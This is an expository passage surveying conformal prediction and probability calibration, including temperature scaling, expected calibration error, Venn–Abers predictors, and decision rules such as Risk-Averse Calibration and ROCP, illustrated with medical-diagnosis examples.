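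Scores sometimes show that an input is unfamiliar. Bellotti and Zhao expect an unusual case to get a large prediction set, which would warn the user. The opposite happened with the postal digits, where many of the last 2,007 images got empty sets and none got a set of more than one digit. The outcome depends on the score. With a nearest-neighbour score, an image far from all earlier ones can fit every digit badly and get an empty set. With a softmax score, an overconfident network can give an unfamiliar image a single label, which gives the user no warning.

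It is more reliable to use a separate score that measures how unusual the input is, whatever its label. Bellotti and Zhao cite a study that used a nearest-neighbour score of this type to find abnormal ship routes. A user who flags inputs with p-values of at most 0.01 will flag at most 1% of ordinary inputs on average. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many of the truly new cases the test will find.

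*CP-POL + PPI*, by Ngnie, combines such a novelty test with split conformal prediction over the known labels. The method also estimates how common new labels are, using conservative bounds that hold for finite samples. Ngnie checked the theory on simulated data and proved that no test based on inputs alone can detect new labels without further assumptions. For example, if a new disease caused exactly the same symptoms as a known one, only a different kind of measurement could tell them apart.

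## How prediction sets compare with calibrated probabilities

A user can check both coverage and calibration by computing frequencies against the true answers, but over different cases. To check a 95% conformal predictor, the user counts how many of all its sets contain the true answer. To check a calibrated probability of 75%, the user counts how many of the cases given 75% turned out positive. Bellotti and Zhao call both properties "well-calibrated", but a method can have one without the other.

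### How to calibrate a classifier's scores

Calibration after training needs labelled cases that the model was not trained on, as split conformal prediction does. The user fits a function on these cases to turn the model's scores into better-calibrated probabilities.

The usual calibration method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers from the last layer by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. For the patient with raw numbers of 0.5, 3, 0 and 1.4 for diseases A to D, a temperature of 2 lowers B's score from 0.75 to 0.51. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, which corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 spreads them out. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the labels never changes. The user typically picks the T that minimises the average of −log(probability of the true label). Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On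 Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, instead minimised a direct measure of miscalibration for six image networks, and the best temperatures ranged from 1.02 to 1.80.

Binning works for yes-or-no outcomes. The user divides the range of scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of calibration cases in its bin that were positive. If 40 calibration patients scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and 26 of them had the disease, every later score in that range becomes 0.65. Patients with scores of 0.81 and 0.89 then get the same probability, so binning loses some information.

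Isotonic regression doesn't need bins chosen in advance. It fits the function with the smallest squared error among those that never decrease as the score rises. Suppose eight calibration patients, in order of rising score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means the patient has the disease. Averaging neighbours until no value is lower than the one before gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 1. The last patient's probability of 1 rests on a single case, which shows how easily the method overfits small samples. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs less data, but it may leave errors that a more flexible method could remove.

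### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). In practice, people estimate it by sorting predictions into bins and computing

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share correct − average stated probability|.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, and the stated probability is that of its top label.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Average stated | Share correct | Gap |
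|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.08. With so few cases, part of this error may be due to chance. Even if the true share correct in the first bin were 60%, the observed share among 20 predictions would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

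Bins can also hide errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which half of all inputs always have a positive outcome and the other half never do. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts instead vary slightly, from 0.495 to 0.505, so that each input gets its own number, then each number belongs to an input whose outcome is certain. The exact ECE, computed without bins, therefore rises from 0 to 0.5. With two bins, one on each side of 0.5, the binned ECE is only 0.0025.

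Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a useful upper limit on the binned ECE can be computed from data for any distribution, but that this is impossible for the exact ECE when the scores vary continuously. They also describe a newer measure, the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. A useful upper limit on this distance can also be computed from data, and in this example the distance is at most 0.0025.

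### Useless forecasts and useless sets

A method can produce calibrated probabilities or meet its coverage guarantee and still be useless. If a disease affects 5% of patients, a forecaster can be calibrated by giving every patient a 5% probability of being sick. A set predictor can achieve 95% coverage by giving a random 95% of patients the set {healthy, sick} and the rest an empty set.

The random sets have 95% coverage at every input. The base-rate forecast lacks a comparable property, since 5% is far too low for a patient with obvious symptoms. But neither output helps a doctor tell one patient from another.

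Both kinds of output therefore need a second measure. For sets, this is their size, which averages 1.9 labels here. For probabilities, it is usually a loss that rewards informative forecasts, such as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The base-rate forecast has a squared error of 0.0475. If a test separates a tenth of patients, who have a 41% risk, from the rest, who have a 1% risk, forecasts of 41% and 1% are also perfectly calibrated, but their squared error is 0.033.

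### Turning probabilities into sets

APS starts from the idea of adding the most probable labels until their probabilities total 0.9. A set built this way can contain the true label less than 90% of the time, even if the top probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for every case, while their true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%. The top label is right 60% of the time, which matches its probability, so the ECE in the table above would be zero for this model. But the set {A, B} has coverage of only 70%. Split conformal prediction using one minus the softmax probability as the score would return all three labels, because C is the true label too often to leave out.

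Sets built this way would be valid if the model were *fully* calibrated, meaning that every label's probability matches its frequency among cases with the same list of probabilities. They would then have at least 90% coverage for each such list, which is more than conformal prediction guarantees. However, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that full calibration is often too strong a condition to hold. With ten labels and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 possible lists, and the user would need enough cases with each one to check its frequencies. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider such strong forms of calibration impractical even for a moderately large number of labels because of the data they require.

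*Trained on Tokens* shows that a weaker form of calibration is enough for coverage. The total probability the model assigns to each set must match, on average, how often the sets contain the true outcome. This single condition is much easier to meet than thousands of separate ones.

### Turning sets into probabilities

The reverse conversion, from prediction sets to probabilities, loses more information. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set doesn't show how likely each of its members is. If a patient's set is {B, D} at 95% confidence, the probability of B could be 90% or 5%. Splitting the 95% equally between the two diseases isn't justified, because coverage doesn't depend on how often each one is the true answer.

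Conformal p-values rank the labels, but they aren't probabilities. For the patient scored against nine calibration cases, diseases A, B and C had p-values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. Dividing each by 0.6 would make them add up to one, but it wouldn't make them match any frequency.

A user could look up how often calibration patients with the set {B, D} had disease B. This is binning with each possible set as a bin, so every bin needs enough patients. Four diseases give 16 possible sets, and ten give 1,024. If the classifier's own scores are available, it makes more sense to calibrate those and report them alongside the set.

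### When calibration is possible without distributional assumptions

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, showed that without assumptions about the distribution, calibration is harder to guarantee than coverage. They consider yes-or-no labels and a fixed model that gives each input a score, and they compare prediction sets with two other goals:

- **Confidence interval:** contains the true frequency of positive labels at the given score, with probability at least 1 − α.
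- **Approximate calibration:** the forecast is within ε of the true frequency of positive labels among cases with that forecast, with probability at least 1 − α.

Confidence intervals and calibrated forecasts are nearly interchangeable. If a forecast of 0.70 is within 0.05 of the true frequency, then 0.65 to 0.75 is a confidence interval. Conversely, the midpoints of confidence intervals are forecasts that are off by at most half the width of the widest interval.

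Gupta and colleagues then prove that if the scores vary continuously, so that no two cases share one, any confidence interval that is valid for every distribution must also serve as a prediction set. It must contain the *label itself*, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. An interval from 0.45 to 0.55 contains neither label, so a method with this guarantee can seldom give such an interval.

Comparing two worlds shows why, as it did for coverage at exact inputs. In one, every patient has a 50% risk of disease. In the other, a coin toss has fixed the label for each score in advance, so the true frequency at any score is either 0 or 1. If no score occurs twice, the data look the same in both worlds. In the world with fixed labels, an interval that contains the true frequency also contains the patient's label, since the two are equal. Because the data look the same, the method's intervals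 must contain the label just as often when every patient has a 50% risk. In that world, the true frequency is 0.5 and the label is 0 or 1, so an interval that contains both has a width of at least 0.5.

For α = 0.1, the average width in such a setting is at least 0.4, however much data the user collects. The guaranteed calibration error ε therefore can't fall below 0.2. This rules out a useful distribution-free guarantee for any method that gives different outputs for different scores, including temperature scaling and Platt scaling (which fits a logistic curve to the scores).

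Binning avoids the problem because many cases share each output, so the user can count how many of them are positive. Isotonic regression also merges scores, so the theorem does not rule it out. Prediction sets avoid the problem because a user can observe a patient's label and check whether the set contained it, whereas nobody can observe whether one patient's risk was 40%.

Temperature scaling can still reduce calibration error despite the theorem. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it reduced the ECE of a network on CIFAR-100 pictures from 8.8% to 3.6%. The world with fixed labels is very erratic, and real risks usually change more smoothly with the score. But a guarantee that relies on this smoothness assumes something about the distribution.

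Prediction sets also have a weakness in the world where everyone has a 50% risk. Gupta and colleagues note that a 90% set must contain both labels at least 80% of the time there, even with unlimited data. A forecast of 50% is far more informative than the set {healthy, sick}, which a patient with a 15% risk could also receive.

### How much data each guarantee needs

Marginal coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration cases, but calibration by binning is only approximate and improves with more data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with K fixed bins and n independent calibration cases, the ECE after binning is at most √(K/(2n)) on average. Gupta and colleagues give a stricter bound that covers all bins at once. The table applies both bounds to ten bins, and for the stricter bound it assumes that each bin has the same number of cases. For comparison, it also shows how much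 coverage varies between calibration sets when the target is 90%.

| Calibration cases | Coverage of sets, standard deviation | Average ECE after binning, at most | Error in every bin at 90% confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 22 points | no useful limit |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 7.1 points | 34 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.2 points | 7 points |

(The last column assumes a frequency near 50% in each bin. The bound is tighter when nearly all the labels in a bin are the same.)

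The comparison slightly favours the sets, because the two columns for binning are upper limits and actual errors are usually smaller. Conformal prediction also estimates only one threshold, and its errors on some types of case can offset its errors on others, whereas the ECE adds up the errors of all ten bins without letting them cancel. If a user asked for coverage in each of ten separate groups, the sets would need more data too.

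Weighting the calibration cases can correct binned probabilities for a known change in the inputs, as it can for conformal prediction. The error bound of Gupta and colleagues then grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. In the earlier example, patients over seventy had a weight of 2.5 and younger ones 0.625, a ratio of 4, so the bound is multiplied by 16.

### Venn–Abers predictors

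Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, found a way to guarantee calibration for any number of cases by giving a pair of probabilities instead of one. (The "Abers" comes from the initials of the five authors who introduced isotonic regression.) Their original method retrains the model for each possible label. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, describe a faster version that trains it once and uses a separate calibration set:

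1. Add the new case to the calibration set with label 0, fit isotonic regression, and read off the new case's probability, p₀.
2. Do the same with label 1 to get p₁.

The eight calibration patients from before have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and a new patient's score falls between the fifth and the sixth. With label 0 for the new patient, the nine labels in order are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, **0**, 1, 0, 1. Isotonic regression gives 0.5 to the third through eighth patients, so p₀ is 0.5. With label 1, the order is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, **1**, 1, 0, 1. The new patient is now in a group of four, three of whom have the disease, so p₁ is 0.75. The output is the pair (0.5, 0.75).

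The probability computed with the true label is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. The proof resembles the one for conformal prediction. With the true label filled in, the new patient is exchangeable with the other eight, and isotonic regression assigns each group a probability equal to the share of its members who have the disease. The new patient is equally likely to be any of the four in the group above, three of whom have the disease, so the patient's chance of disease is 3/4, which matches the assigned probability.

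The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the user doesn't know the true label and so can't tell which of the two numbers is calibrated. With no calibration data, the pair is always (0, 1). The number that matches the label is then perfectly calibrated, but the pair is as uninformative as a set with every label. A narrow pair can also be useless. Vovk and Petej point out that a method can ignore the inputs and still have the guarantee. If 30 of 99 past patients had the disease, such a method gives every new patient the pair (0.30, 0.31).

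The pair of probabilities from Venn-Abers calibration is most useful when the scores are informative and the two numbers are close together. According to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the pair converges to a single value as the data grow, because one extra case then barely changes the isotonic fit. A wide gap indicates that the probability is uncertain, which a single calibrated number cannot show.

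A user who needs one number can merge the pair. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives the formula

p = m + (p₁ − p₀)(1/2 − m),

where m is the average of p₀ and p₁. For (0.5, 0.75) this is 0.594, slightly closer to 1/2 than the plain average of 0.625. The merged number no longer has the guarantee. In experiments by Vovk and colleagues, however, merged probabilities from a cross-validated version were consistently more accurate than those from Platt scaling or ordinary isotonic regression.

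Venn–Abers predictors belong to a broader class called Venn predictors, which group similar cases and report the share of positive ones in the new case's group. Vovk and Petej also prove that essentially any method that ignores the order of the data and has the same calibration guarantee must produce output that includes a Venn predictor's output. This result is a counterpart to the universality of conformal prediction.

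The method was originally limited to two labels. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends it to regression by fitting once with the lowest possible answer for the new case and once with the highest, which requires a bounded range of answers. Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, remove that limit by adding an element of conformal prediction. They report that their predictions are somewhat more accurate than those of standard regressors when the training set is large. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) also combines isotonic regression with conformal prediction, to get confidence intervals for calibrated predictions.

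### Does temperature scaling make sets smaller?

Many users apply temperature scaling before conformal prediction, expecting better probabilities to give better sets. Coverage stays valid if they choose the temperature on separate data. The effect on set size depends on the nonconformity score.

Dabah and Tirer measured set sizes at α = 0.1 before and after temperature scaling. The table shows the average number of labels per set for three of their six networks.

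| Data set and network | Temperature | One minus softmax | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

Temperature scaling hardly changed the sets based on one minus the softmax probability, but it made the APS and RAPS sets larger. With ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the sets grew for about a third of the images, stayed the same size for about half, and shrank slightly for a small minority, so the increase was not caused by a few extreme cases.

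Xi and colleagues found the same with six calibration methods on CIFAR-100. All six reduced the ECE but enlarged the APS and RAPS sets at α = 0.1. The method with the lowest ECE, which trains the network on blended images, increased the average APS set size from 4.9 to 12.5 labels. *LATA* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, also reports that APS and RAPS sets are larger at higher temperatures, while sets built with the one-minus-softmax score change little in size.

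This happens because a higher temperature affects easy and hard inputs differently. The easy input from earlier has softmax scores of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the hard one has 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Suppose the calibration case that sets the APS threshold has the same scores as the hard input, and its true label ranks third. The threshold is then 0.28 + 0.26 + 0.24 = 0.78. Each prediction set adds labels from the highest score down until their total reaches the threshold, so the easy input gets one label and the hard input gets three. At a temperature of 2, the hard input's scores barely change, so the threshold falls only to 0.765 and the hard input still gets three labels. But the easy input's top score falls to 0.65, which is below the threshold, so its set needs a second label.

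Dabah and Tirer prove that raising the temperature above 1 always lowers the APS and RAPS thresholds. Their explanation of why the prediction sets can still get larger is less complete, because it assumes that the same calibration example determines the threshold before and after scaling and considers only small changes in the scores.

When the score is one minus the softmax probability and there are only two labels, temperature scaling can't change the prediction sets, because it preserves the order of the scores across all inputs. With more labels the order can change, but temperature scaling made little difference in these experiments.

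The larger sets that APS produces after temperature scaling cover classes more evenly. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet50, coverage in the worst 5% of classes was off by an average of 12.6 percentage points before scaling and 9.0 points after. Dabah and Tirer therefore suggest using two temperatures, one to calibrate the probabilities shown to the user and another to choose between small sets and even coverage.

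Lower temperatures generally give smaller sets. With one ImageNet network, Xi and colleagues reduced the average APS set from 20 labels to 5 by lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5. Below about 0.2, however, another network's sets grew again, because the computer rounded very small probabilities to zero and could no longer rank those labels. Xi and colleagues propose a method that picks the temperature to make the sets small instead of minimising the usual calibration loss.

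### The argument from coherence

Conformal prediction can also produce something that looks like a full probability distribution, such as the conformal predictive distributions used in regression. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) accepts the coverage guarantee but argues that it is wrong to treat such a distribution as a Bayesian belief about the next answer, to be updated as new information arrives.

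One of their objections is that a conformal set for a given input can depend on how common other inputs are. The bone-age predictor described earlier has errors with a standard deviation of 6 months in one group and 16 months in another. If the first group makes up 80% of cases, a single 90% margin is about 13.4 months on each side. If the groups are equally common, it is about 20.5 months. A child in the first group therefore gets a much wider interval when the groups are equally common, although that child's likely bone age is the same. A Bayesian prediction from a correct model of the answers given the inputs would not change.

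Another objection concerns predictions over time. When there are no input variables, conformal prediction gives the next number an equal chance of falling into each of the n + 1 intervals into which n past numbers divide the number line. Datta and colleagues prove that no ordinary probability distribution over an infinite exchangeable sequence can have these as its conditional probabilities at every step. Weakening the rules of probability makes them possible, but then a basic consistency condition fails. The condition requires, for example, that someone who will give rain a probability of at least 60% after tonight's forecast, whatever it is, already gives it at least 60% now. When the condition fails, an opponent can offer an infinite series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.

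Datta and colleagues also show that ranks discard information, so for some decisions a user with only the ranks does worse than one with the full data. They recommend conformal prediction as a final check on a model's output. If a later stage needs to update or reuse the uncertainty, it should use the model's probability distribution instead of the conformal set.

These objections do not affect someone who, like Shafer and Vovk, treats the 95% as a full probability only before the data arrive.

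The objection about other inputs also applies to most calibrated probabilities. If a bin contains patients with different risks, its probability changes with the mix of patients. Bayesian predictions avoid this only if the model is correct, and a coherent forecaster with a wrong model can be badly calibrated. Vovk and colleagues themselves say that Venn predictors have an advantage over conformal predictors because they give probabilities, which a user can combine with the drawbacks and benefits of each action. But a Venn–Abers predictor gives two probabilities for the same outcome, so it doesn't provide a single coherent distribution either.

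## Choosing actions from a set or from probabilities

Suppose that treating a patient for disease B has a loss of 1, whether or not the patient has B, and that leaving B untreated has a loss of 4. If p is the probability of B, the expected loss is 1 with treatment and 4p without it. Treatment therefore has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 0.25.

Two patients have the same prediction set of possible diseases, {A, B}. The probability of B is 0.15 for the first patient and 0.50 for the second, and the remaining probability is on A. A doctor who sees only the set might use a worst-case rule, which picks the action with the smallest maximum loss over the diseases in the set. For {A, B}, the maximum loss is 1 with treatment and 4 without, so the doctor treats both patients.

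| Rule | First patient | Second patient | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | no treatment, 0.60 | treatment, 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Worst case over the set | treatment, 1.00 | treatment, 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Never treat | no treatment, 0.60 | no treatment, 2.00 | 2.60 |

The worst-case rule recommends treatment whenever B is in the set, so its recommendations depend on the cutoff for including a disease. Suppose the set contains every disease with a softmax score of at least 0.10 and the scores are correct. The rule then recommends treatment as often as if missing B carried a loss of 10 instead of 4. A cutoff of 0.25 would give the same decisions as minimizing expected loss with the probabilities. But the cutoff is determined by the coverage target, not by the loss from missing B. The rule can also undertreat. If missing B carried a loss of 20, a patient with an 8% chance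 of B would still fall below the 0.10 cutoff and go untreated, at an expected loss of 1.6.

### The case for probabilities

Hullman and colleagues compare prediction sets and probabilities as information for someone who wants to minimise an expected loss. Calibrated probabilities are enough for this goal. Among patients with a forecast of 0.15, 15% have B, so a doctor who knows only the forecast can't do better than to leave them all untreated. The same argument applies to every other forecast and table of losses. A hospital where missing B carries a loss of 10 can use the same forecasts with a threshold of 0.10.

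A prediction set doesn't determine which action to take. One doctor might treat whenever B is in the set, another only when B is the sole member, and a third might consider all the members equally likely. The first and third would treat both patients above, and the second would treat neither. Coverage doesn't show which doctor is right, and even the best rule based only on the set must give both patients the same action.

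The argument for probabilities assumes that the decision maker has no other information. Suppose that a fifth of the patients with a forecast of 0.15 have a rash that isn't recorded in the model's inputs, and that 55% of these have B, compared with 5% of the others. The forecast is calibrated, since 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% is 15%, but a doctor should treat the patients with the rash. The doctor can't work out from the forecast alone how far to raise the probability when there is a rash. That depends on how much of the information the rash provides is already reflected in the forecast, which the doctor can learn only from records that include both. A doctor who knows the rash to be a strong sign of B may need only a list of plausible diseases from the model.

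The other limit is that full calibration requires a lot of data when a decision depends on the probabilities of many labels, not just the probability of B.

### Decisions from partly calibrated forecasts

An inaccurate forecast can still lead to the right action. If 20% of the patients with a forecast of 0.15 have B, leaving them untreated is still the best action, because both numbers are below 0.25. If 30% have it, leaving them untreated costs an average of 1.2 per patient, while treating them would cost 1. In general, an error of at most ε in the probability of B adds at most 4ε to the expected cost per patient, so an error of 5 percentage points adds at most 0.2.

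Decision calibration, proposed in 2021, aims for accuracy only where it affects the choice of action. A strong version groups cases by the action the forecasts recommend and requires the average forecast for each label to match that label's frequency in each group. The treatment decision creates two groups, patients with forecasts above 0.25 and the rest. In each group, the average forecast must equal the share who have B. More than 25% of the first group and at most 25% of the second then have B, so reversing the recommendation for either whole group wouldn't reduce the expected loss. With four actions and four labels, there are 16 averages to check, no matter how many different forecasts the model makes.

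This is much easier to achieve than full calibration, but it has two drawbacks. A rule that used the exact forecasts might still do better than the recommendations. Forecasts calibrated for one threshold may also be miscalibrated on each side of another, so a hospital that weighs errors differently has to check them again. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 and 2024 that extends the idea to many users with different goals, provided they all want to maximise expected utility.

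### The case for sets

Kiyani and colleagues consider a decision maker with a different goal, who wants a guaranteed level of utility in all but a share α of cases. Utility is the opposite of cost, so higher is better. For each input x, the decision maker chooses an action a(x) and states a level ν(x), called a utility certificate, such that

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the true answer is y. The aim is to make the certificates as high as possible on average. In finance, the level that an outcome reaches with probability 1 − α is known as the value at risk.

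This goal can lead to a different treatment decision. The first patient has an 85% chance of having A. If the doctor wants 80% certainty, the guarantee only has to cover A, so leaving the patient untreated guarantees a cost of 0, which is lower than the cost of treatment. At 90% certainty, the guarantee must also cover B. Leaving the patient untreated could then cost 4, so the doctor treats.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, when α is below 0.5, the best policy for someone who has this goal and knows only the sets and their marginal coverage of 1 − α is to choose the action with the highest minimum utility over the set. This max-min rule is the worst-case rule from the treatment example, stated in terms of utility. It is best in that no other policy gives a higher guarantee under the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage.

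A second theorem shows that this decision maker can do as well with suitably chosen sets as with full probability distributions. Suppose the best possible policy may use the full distribution for each input, and let each input's set contain every label for which the policy's action reaches its certificate. The certificates hold with probability at least 1 − α, so these sets contain the true label at least that often. The max-min rule on these sets guarantees at least the same utility, because the policy's original action is still available. Conversely, any sets with coverage of 1 − α give valid certificates, since the max-min action reaches its guaranteed utility whenever the true label is in the set.

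### Sets designed for a decision

The right sets depend on the utilities. Kiyani and colleagues use this table, which they built with AI assistance, for decisions based on chest X-rays:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

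For the set {normal}, the max-min rule chooses "no action", which guarantees a utility of 10. For {normal, COVID-19}, it chooses "more testing", which guarantees 4. More testing also gives at least 4 for the other two conditions, so adding them to the set raises coverage without lowering the guaranteed utility. Mean set size is therefore the wrong measure of efficiency here, because a set of all four labels, though useless as a diagnosis, is at least as good as a set of two for this decision.

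To see which patients should get the larger sets, suppose that two types are equally common. The first has a 70% chance of being normal, a 20% chance of COVID-19 and a 5% chance of each of the other conditions. The second has a 95% chance of being normal. For either type, replacing {normal} with the full set lowers the guaranteed utility from 10 to 4, but it adds 30 percentage points of coverage for the first type and only 5 for the second. If α is 0.025, the best solution is to give the full set to the first type and {normal} to the second. Average coverage is then 97.5% and the average guaranteed utility is 7.

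The general solution puts a price β on coverage. Write θ(x, t) for the highest utility that any action can guarantee for input x with probability t. Each input gets the coverage t that maximises

θ(x, t) + βt.

At β = 50, {normal} scores 10 + 50 × 0.7 = 45 for the first type and the full set scores 4 + 50 = 54, so the first type gets the full set. For the second type, {normal} scores 57.5 and the full set 54, so it gets {normal}. A single number β therefore determines all the sets, as the threshold does in ordinary split conformal prediction.

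In practice the probabilities come from a model and may be wrong, so Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) uses a calibration set to choose β. For each candidate label of a new case, it

1. adds the new case to the calibration set with that label;
2. finds the smallest β at which the sets contain the labels of at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 cases;
3. keeps the candidate if it belongs to the new case's set at this β.

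Under exchangeability, the final set has coverage of at least 1 − α however good or bad the model is, so the utility guarantee holds. A better model gives higher certificates. Unlike ordinary conformal sets, these sets need not be nested, so a smaller α can remove a label as well as add one.

### Experiments with Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues trained an image network on a public collection of chest X-rays and used 10% of the images for calibration and 20% for testing. They compared RAC with two alternatives. One applied the max-min rule to ordinary conformal sets built with three different scores. The other calibrated the network's probabilities for the decision and chose the action with the highest expected utility.

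RAC gave higher certificates than the other sets at every α, and higher average utility. The calibrated probabilities had the highest average utility, as theory predicts, but they led to no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. RAC at α = 0.02 reduced this share to below 10% and lost less than 5% of the average utility.

A second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film with rating y has a utility of y − 3, and not recommending it has a utility of 0. The max-min rule therefore recommends a film whose prediction set is {4, 5} but not one whose prediction set is {2, 3, 4, 5}. At α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower.

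The COVID-19 result is weaker evidence against choosing actions from probabilities than it looks, because the utility table favours inaction. For a patient with a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of having COVID-19, no action has an expected utility of 6 and more testing has 5.6. Most doctors would want to test such a patient, which suggests that the table understates the harm of missing COVID-19 and should be corrected. Someone who accepts the table and wants the highest average utility should also accept the missed cases.

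The guarantee is also marginal, so errors can be concentrated in one group. In the example with two types of patient, the full sets can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the patients who receive no action, and 5% of them are ill instead of 2.5%. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each action, and the effect of wrong utilities, to future work. Each new utility table requires new sets, and it is an open question whether one set of predictions could serve many risk-averse users with different utilities.

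### Losses outside the set

The max-min rule ignores everything outside the set. If a patient's set is {A}, the rule never selects treatment for B, whether the loss from missing B is 4 or 4 million. This suits someone who wants a guarantee for a share 1 − α of cases and doesn't mind how bad the rest are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead look for the rule that minimises the worst-case expected loss.

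They suppose that an opponent chooses the probabilities of the labels but has to give the set a total probability of at least 1 − α. For a given action, the opponent does most damage by putting as much probability as allowed on the worst label outside the set, if that is worse than everything inside, and the rest on the worst label inside. The expected loss is then

L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0),

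where L_in and L_out are the highest losses inside and outside the set. The best action is the one that makes this number smallest. When α is zero, the rule is the same as the max-min rule.

Suppose the prediction set is {A}, α = 0.05, and treating for B has a loss of 1. If missing B has a loss of 4, not treating has a worst-case expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the doctor doesn't treat for B. If missing B has a loss of 30, the worst-case expected loss is 1.5, so the doctor treats for B even though it isn't in the set.

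The theory assumes coverage of 1 − α at every input. Useful sets can't guarantee this in general, so the true expected loss may exceed the calculated one. The practical algorithm, risk-optimal conformal prediction (ROCP), builds its sets for this rule but guarantees only marginal coverage, so the evidence that it improves decisions is empirical.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the chest X-ray experiment with two tables of losses and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The first table was equivalent to the utilities above. ROCP had a slightly higher average loss than RAC but made fewer critical mistakes, in which a sick patient is given the worst possible action. With ordinary conformal sets, the two decision rules gave nearly identical results.

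In the second table, the losses from severe mistakes were ten times larger, so taking no action for a patient with COVID-19 had a loss of 100 instead of 10. The average loss of RAC rose sharply at larger values of α, while ROCP had a stable average loss and made almost no critical mistakes. By the formula, taking no action for the set {normal} has a worst-case expected loss of 100α, and more testing has a loss of 6. The ROCP rule therefore switches to testing once α exceeds 0.06, but the max-min rule never does.

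Even here, choosing actions from calibrated probabilities gave about the same average loss as ROCP. The higher losses also change which action has the lowest expected loss. For the patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19, taking no action now has an expected loss of 40, compared with 4.4 for more testing.

Another experiment used photographs from a car's viewpoint, with eight possible states depending on whether something was close ahead, to the left or to the right. ROCP's average loss was no higher than that of any alternative, and from α = 0.03 upwards its decision rule also improved the results of ordinary conformal sets. Wang and Dobriban call this a toy experiment because the actions and losses only roughly imitated driving.

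### Recht's objections and Hullman's replies

These results assume that a guaranteed set is a sensible basis for a decision. The computer scientist Ben Recht disputed this in a series of blog posts in early 2024. In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Jessica Hullman summarises his objections and replies to them.

Recht's first objection is that marginal coverage isn't what people need for making decisions, because a doctor wants a guarantee for the patient at hand. Recht also complains that researchers focus on guarantees and neglect interval width. With only two data points, for example, the method can guarantee 95% coverage only by making the interval the whole number line. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* raises a similar concern about small medical data sets.

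Hullman accepts these limits but points out that ordinary confidence intervals share many of them. Their guarantee is also about the method, and it depends on assumptions that users usually can't check. Hullman argues that the value of a set depends on the decision and on what the doctor would otherwise see. A list of the three most probable diagnoses for every patient has no guarantee, and its fixed length doesn't indicate how uncertain the model is. Recht also seems to overlook methods with separate guarantees for groups or labels. In a later post, Hullman warns against dismissing a class of methods because of what its simplest version can do.

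The second objection is that acting on a prediction changes the data. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, and doctors give these patients extra care. Fewer of them return, so new patients are no longer exchangeable with those in the calibration set. The problem is smaller for a diagnosis, because the patient already has the disease when the doctor acts. But the doctor's decision can still affect which patients get the test that confirms it.

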